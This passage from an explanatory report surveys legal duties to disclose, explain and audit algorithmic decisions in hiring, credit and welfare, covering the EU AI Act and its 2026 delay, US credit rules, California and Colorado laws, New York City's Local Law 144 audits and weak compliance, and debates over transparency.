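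The iTutorGroup case shows that discrimination is easiest to detect when a secret rule uses a trait such as age directly. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. That test would probably have failed against software that inferred age from many small facts, and the applicant might never have known there were grounds to sue.

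## Legal duties to disclose, explain and audit, and how far they are met

The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup's software had to suspect discrimination first, but several governments have created duties that apply before anyone suspects it. A duty to disclose can end secrecy and force companies to keep records, but it does not make a complicated model easier to understand. A duty to give reasons goes a little further, because companies may have to choose models whose decisions they can explain. An audit of results works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the auditor gets the figures.

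### Duties to disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed disclosure rules. Most of them cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and parts of policing. The provider (the company that develops a system) must write technical documentation for the authorities, describing the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, its training data and the provider's tests for discriminatory effects. Under such a rule, the maker of the American hospital software would have had to write down that the software predicted costs, not illness.

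The provider must also give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. This would reduce secrecy between companies, such as between SCHUFA and the lenders that used its scores. Neither document would explain why a neural network refused a particular person.

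None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company that follows an official standard complies with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing, for example. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones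 the problem.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a biased scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years. It might also hesitate to repair the model, because a large enough repair would end the exemption.

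The Act also provides for a public database in which providers have to register their high-risk systems and public authorities have to register the ones they use. Private employers and banks do not have to register the systems they use, so a job applicant could find out that a screening product exists without learning that the employer who rejected her had bought it. Entries on policing and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

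A provider may decide that a product in a listed field is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the product. The original Act required the entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons, but the 2026 amendment removed this requirement. The public will see which exemption the provider claims, but only the authorities can ask for the assessment behind it.

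The Act may give equality bodies more information than it gives the public. Under the amended rules, they can obtain documentation they need for their work through the authority that supervises the system. Once the documentation exists, an equality body could see how a provider tested for discrimination, which a rejected applicant could not do.

Some governments keep registers of the algorithms their own agencies use. These registers address a basic kind of chosen opacity, in which people do not know that a system exists. But agencies usually describe their own systems, and the descriptions may be wrong. For example, the Dutch register's entry for Rotterdam's welfare model was wrong about age.

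Registers can also be incomplete. A state audit of how New York City governs AI found that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the list published in March 2026 contained a record number of tools. Agencies could be reporting more honestly, or they could just be using more algorithms. An auditor could check which explanation is right by comparing the list with the city's software contracts.

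China has required companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator since March 2022. The duty covers recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and video apps. A company must report the algorithm's type and use, and submit a self-assessment, within ten working days of launching the service. The public gets a short description, so the state learns more about the system than its users do. Because the duty depends on political influence rather than harm to individuals, a bank's credit model could refuse thousands of people without having to be filed. The same rules do prohibit companies from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits.

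### Duties to explain a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the right also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, which fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. A lender could not avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each refusal.

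It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The postponement covers only three sections of the Act, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Article 86 is in none of them, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 doesn't require it to explain any decisions before then. The same problem affects the duty to register.

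American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that her score was too low. The official commentary on the rules accepts several ways of finding the main reasons, such as listing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average.

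The imaginary bank can do this with its formula, in which each missed payment adds 0.9 to the total and each year at the same address subtracts 0.1. Its average applicant has missed 0.5 payments and lived at the same address for eight years.

| | Two missed payments, three years at address | One missed payment, just moved in |
|---|---|---|
| Added by missed payments | 0.9 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.35 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 |
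| Added by length of residence | 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.50 | 0.1 × (8 − 0) = 0.80 |
| Main reason for refusal | missed payments | length of residence |

The second applicant would learn that the bank counts length of residence, and might suspect that this works against immigrants. But the commentary lets the bank write just "length of residence", without saying that hers was too short or how much longer she would have needed. She also would not learn how many other newcomers the bank refused.

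To explain a neural network's decision, the lender would need a method such as Shapley values, and the ranking of the reasons could depend on which version the lender chose.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, has changed its emphasis. In 2020 it stressed the flexibility the rules give lenders that use AI. In 2022 it warned that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot just tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real reason was something else. It has since cut back its equal-credit rules. But Congress put the duty to state specific reasons in the Act itself, so the bureau cannot abolish it by changing its guidance.

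California and Colorado will extend duties of this kind well beyond credit on 1 January 2027, when rules covering lending, housing, education, employment and health care take effect in both states. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states' rules in *A view from DC*.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue | organisations of any size, including non-profits |
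| Which systems | those that make a significant decision without human involvement | those that materially influence a consequential decision |
| Before the decision | a detailed notice, including the kinds of data that affect the result | a general notice that the organisation uses such a system |
| Afterwards | on request, how the system processed the person's data and how the business used the result | after an adverse decision, a plain description that covers the system's role |
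| What the person can do | opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, with exceptions | ask how to correct wrong data |

A business in California can avoid the rules by putting a person in charge of the decision. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to overrule it. These conditions are stricter than requiring someone to sign off on the decision, but a person can meet all three and still follow bad advice, as many participants did in experiments on explanations. An enforcer could ask how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. If it happens only twice in a thousand cases, the human review probably adds little.

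One of California's exceptions could indirectly encourage audits. An employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether candidates can do the job and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A careful employer would want test results before relying on the exception.

Colorado's law covers more systems but requires less detail. The applicant to the imaginary bank could get a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, but not the score, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

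### Audits and impact assessments

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, lets employers screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

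The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the same share for the most-selected group. The employer whose model rejects everyone from postcode X would have to publish a ratio of 0.25. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including whether to examine only the tool or the whole hiring process, and how to get access to the algorithm.

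Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this count can miss a disparity.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 40 | 0 |
| 50–79 | 10 | 50 |
| Below 50 | 50 | 50 |

In a hypothetical pool of candidates, exactly half of the men and half of the women score at least 50, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the 40 highest scorers are all men, so an employer that interviews those 40 would interview only men. Filippi and colleagues found similar failures in real recruitment data, and argue that an auditor should compare the groups' scores over the whole range.

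The audits also cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so Derek Mobley could not have learned anything about age or disability from one. Several employers can share an audit based on pooled data, and the pymetrics study showed how pooling across jobs can hide a disparity. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list the reliability of the data and the groups covered among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in broader requirements, but they have also seen the difficulties first-hand.

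*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool. The published figure might still help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, which gives the employer a good reason not to publish it.

Canada's federal government relies more on self-assessment. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must fill in a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or assist certain decisions about people. Answers that suggest more risk score more points. Two of the questions, whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to interpret or explain, correspond closely to chosen and intrinsic opacity.

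The points place a system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the possible range. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts and more human involvement. If the department has planned at least 80% of the listed safeguards, the system's score falls by 15%, so a system with 55% of the possible risk points would drop from level III to level II. The department must publish the results.

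The questionnaire forces officials to think about these issues before they buy a system, while they can still easily change their minds. But it scores intentions and safeguards, not outcomes, so a department could answer every question honestly and still not know that its model refuses twice as many women as men. The directive separately requires testing for bias, which is more likely to reveal such a disparity. The directive does not cover private companies, and a bill that would have created duties for them lapsed in January 2025.

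Many firms avoid collecting the data on group membership that an audit needs, and the EU has tried to remove one obstacle. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, where the processing is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. A bank now has a clearer legal basis for checking a bought-in model for ethnic bias, but the permission does not require it to do so.

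### How many employers comply in New York

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the audit reports and notices that Local Law 144 requires employers to post. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted a report.

The compliance rate is unknown because the duties apply only to employers that use a covered tool, and the students could not see which employers did. The 18 reports found among the 391 employers would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

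Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no algorithm, uses one that falls outside the city's definition, or is breaking the law. The definition covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and the city's rules exclude a score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and one with a bad audit result has an incentive to decide that its tool is not.

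The missing notices are slightly more revealing. At least five employers had posted an audit report but no notice, and by publishing the audit they had more or less admitted to using a covered tool. But the rules also allow employers to notify candidates by post or email, which the students would not have seen.

Other counts are also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites an estimate of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. These numbers make widespread non-compliance plausible in a city with thousands of large employers, but here too the number of employers required to publish an audit is unknown.

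Published audits may also go unread. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints about the law. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three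 reached the right place.

The comparison of 17 problems with one is better evidence than the low number of postings, because both sets of officials looked at the same companies. It shows that the city missed apparent breaches visible from outside, but not how many employers hide a covered tool completely. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Relying on complaints makes this worse, since applicants who do not know that software screened them will not complain about it.

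The city could reduce the problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a screening tool and, if it does, why it believes the tool is exempt. Inspectors can do little when an employer discloses nothing, but they could check a declaration against the employer's software contracts. The EU's database applies a similar idea to providers that consider their systems exempt.

Enforcement may become stricter. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders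 a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The American dispute over federal and state rules

While some states and cities add duties, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it less priority, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then retreated from it. In December 2025 he issued another order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results.

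Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower and concentrates on notices, explanations, correction and human review. Someone refused a loan will learn more about her own case, but may learn little about how the lender treats her group.

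Even the narrower law is contested. Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October 2026 and has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. Zweifel-Keegan still expects the new duties to begin on 1 January.

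Supporters of the federal policy argue that the law should punish unequal treatment, not unequal results. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever its results differ by race, it may quietly use race to make them match, which is direct discrimination against someone else. Supporters also object to the cost of following different rules in every state. For example, Illinois has since January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes California's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

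The claim about false results is true where two groups default at different rates, but not where the disparity comes from a bad label, as it did in the hospital software. A law that makes companies investigate disparities can therefore make models either more or less accurate.

Opacity also strengthens the case for looking at results. If the law considers only intent, a claimant needs the evidence that a black box conceals, whereas a regulator can check results by demanding the pass rates for each group. A single federal duty to report results would resolve the reasonable complaint about many different state laws just as well as having no duty would.

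### Should the public see everything?

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the position that organisations should disclose everything to everyone, from the training data to the finished model, and then tests this against four objections.

The first objection is privacy. Training data contain records about real people, and once they are public anyone can copy and sell them. De Laat would therefore show whole datasets only to oversight bodies and let each person inspect their own entry. The risk is real, as Rotterdam showed when it accidentally released welfare recipients' data. It is much lower for totals by group, unless a group is very small.

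Disclosure can also have perverse effects, chiefly by helping people game the system. De Laat contrasts predictions with rankings of hotels. If hotel owners learn that guests' ratings of cleanliness count, they clean the rooms, which is what everyone wants. But if a tax office treats large charity donations as a sign of tax evasion, an evader who finds out can stop declaring them. Evading detection always has some disadvantage for the evader, and researchers have tried to build models that exploit this, but early results with spam filters showed only a modest improvement.

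Another perverse effect of disclosure is stigma. If a police force announces that its model treats members of an ethnic minority as suspicious, it may encourage prejudice against them. De Laat sees this as a reason to show such models only to oversight bodies. But secrecy also protects the organisation that chose to use the trait. Publishing the Dutch benefits office's nationality indicator in 2016 might have offended foreign residents, but it could also have ended the indicator's use years sooner.

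The third objection is that disclosure would help competitors. De Laat observes that open-source software companies compete without secrecy, but that few others are willing to try. The practical compromise is to let oversight bodies inspect the models under a duty of confidentiality, starting with models used for public purposes.

The last objection is that disclosure achieves little if even experts cannot interpret the model. De Laat accepts that publishing such a model allows little more than a technical check of its accuracy, and concludes that organisations should prefer interpretable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

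De Laat recommends full transparency for oversight bodies only, and full explanations for the people affected. This deals well with privacy and trade secrets, but its success depends heavily on the oversight body. New York's department had the power to investigate and still missed most of the problems. In Rotterdam, journalists rather than the government-backed auditors ran the model and measured its effects.

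The public therefore needs enough information to notice when an oversight body is failing. Cofone and Strandburg's staged disclosure, which starts by publishing results for each group, meets this need better. Oversight bodies also need permission to run a system themselves, since its documentation may be as unreliable as the entry in the Dutch register.

Companies complain about the cost of these duties, and Crenshaw notes that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. The EU has responded by simplifying documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is understandable, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a small vendor can screen applicants for dozens of large employers. Some duties are also much cheaper than others. Explaining every refusal takes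 continuing effort, while a company that already records outcomes and group membership can calculate each group's pass rate in a spreadsheet.

The other complaint is that audits become a formality. Local Law 144 makes this easy, since an employer can choose a vendor's pooled audit, publish a reassuring average and keep using the tool. Requiring results for each job and across the whole range of scores would make a disparity harder to hide. The law could also require employers with a large disparity to justify it or look for a less discriminatory model. These changes would still affect only employers that admit to using a covered tool.
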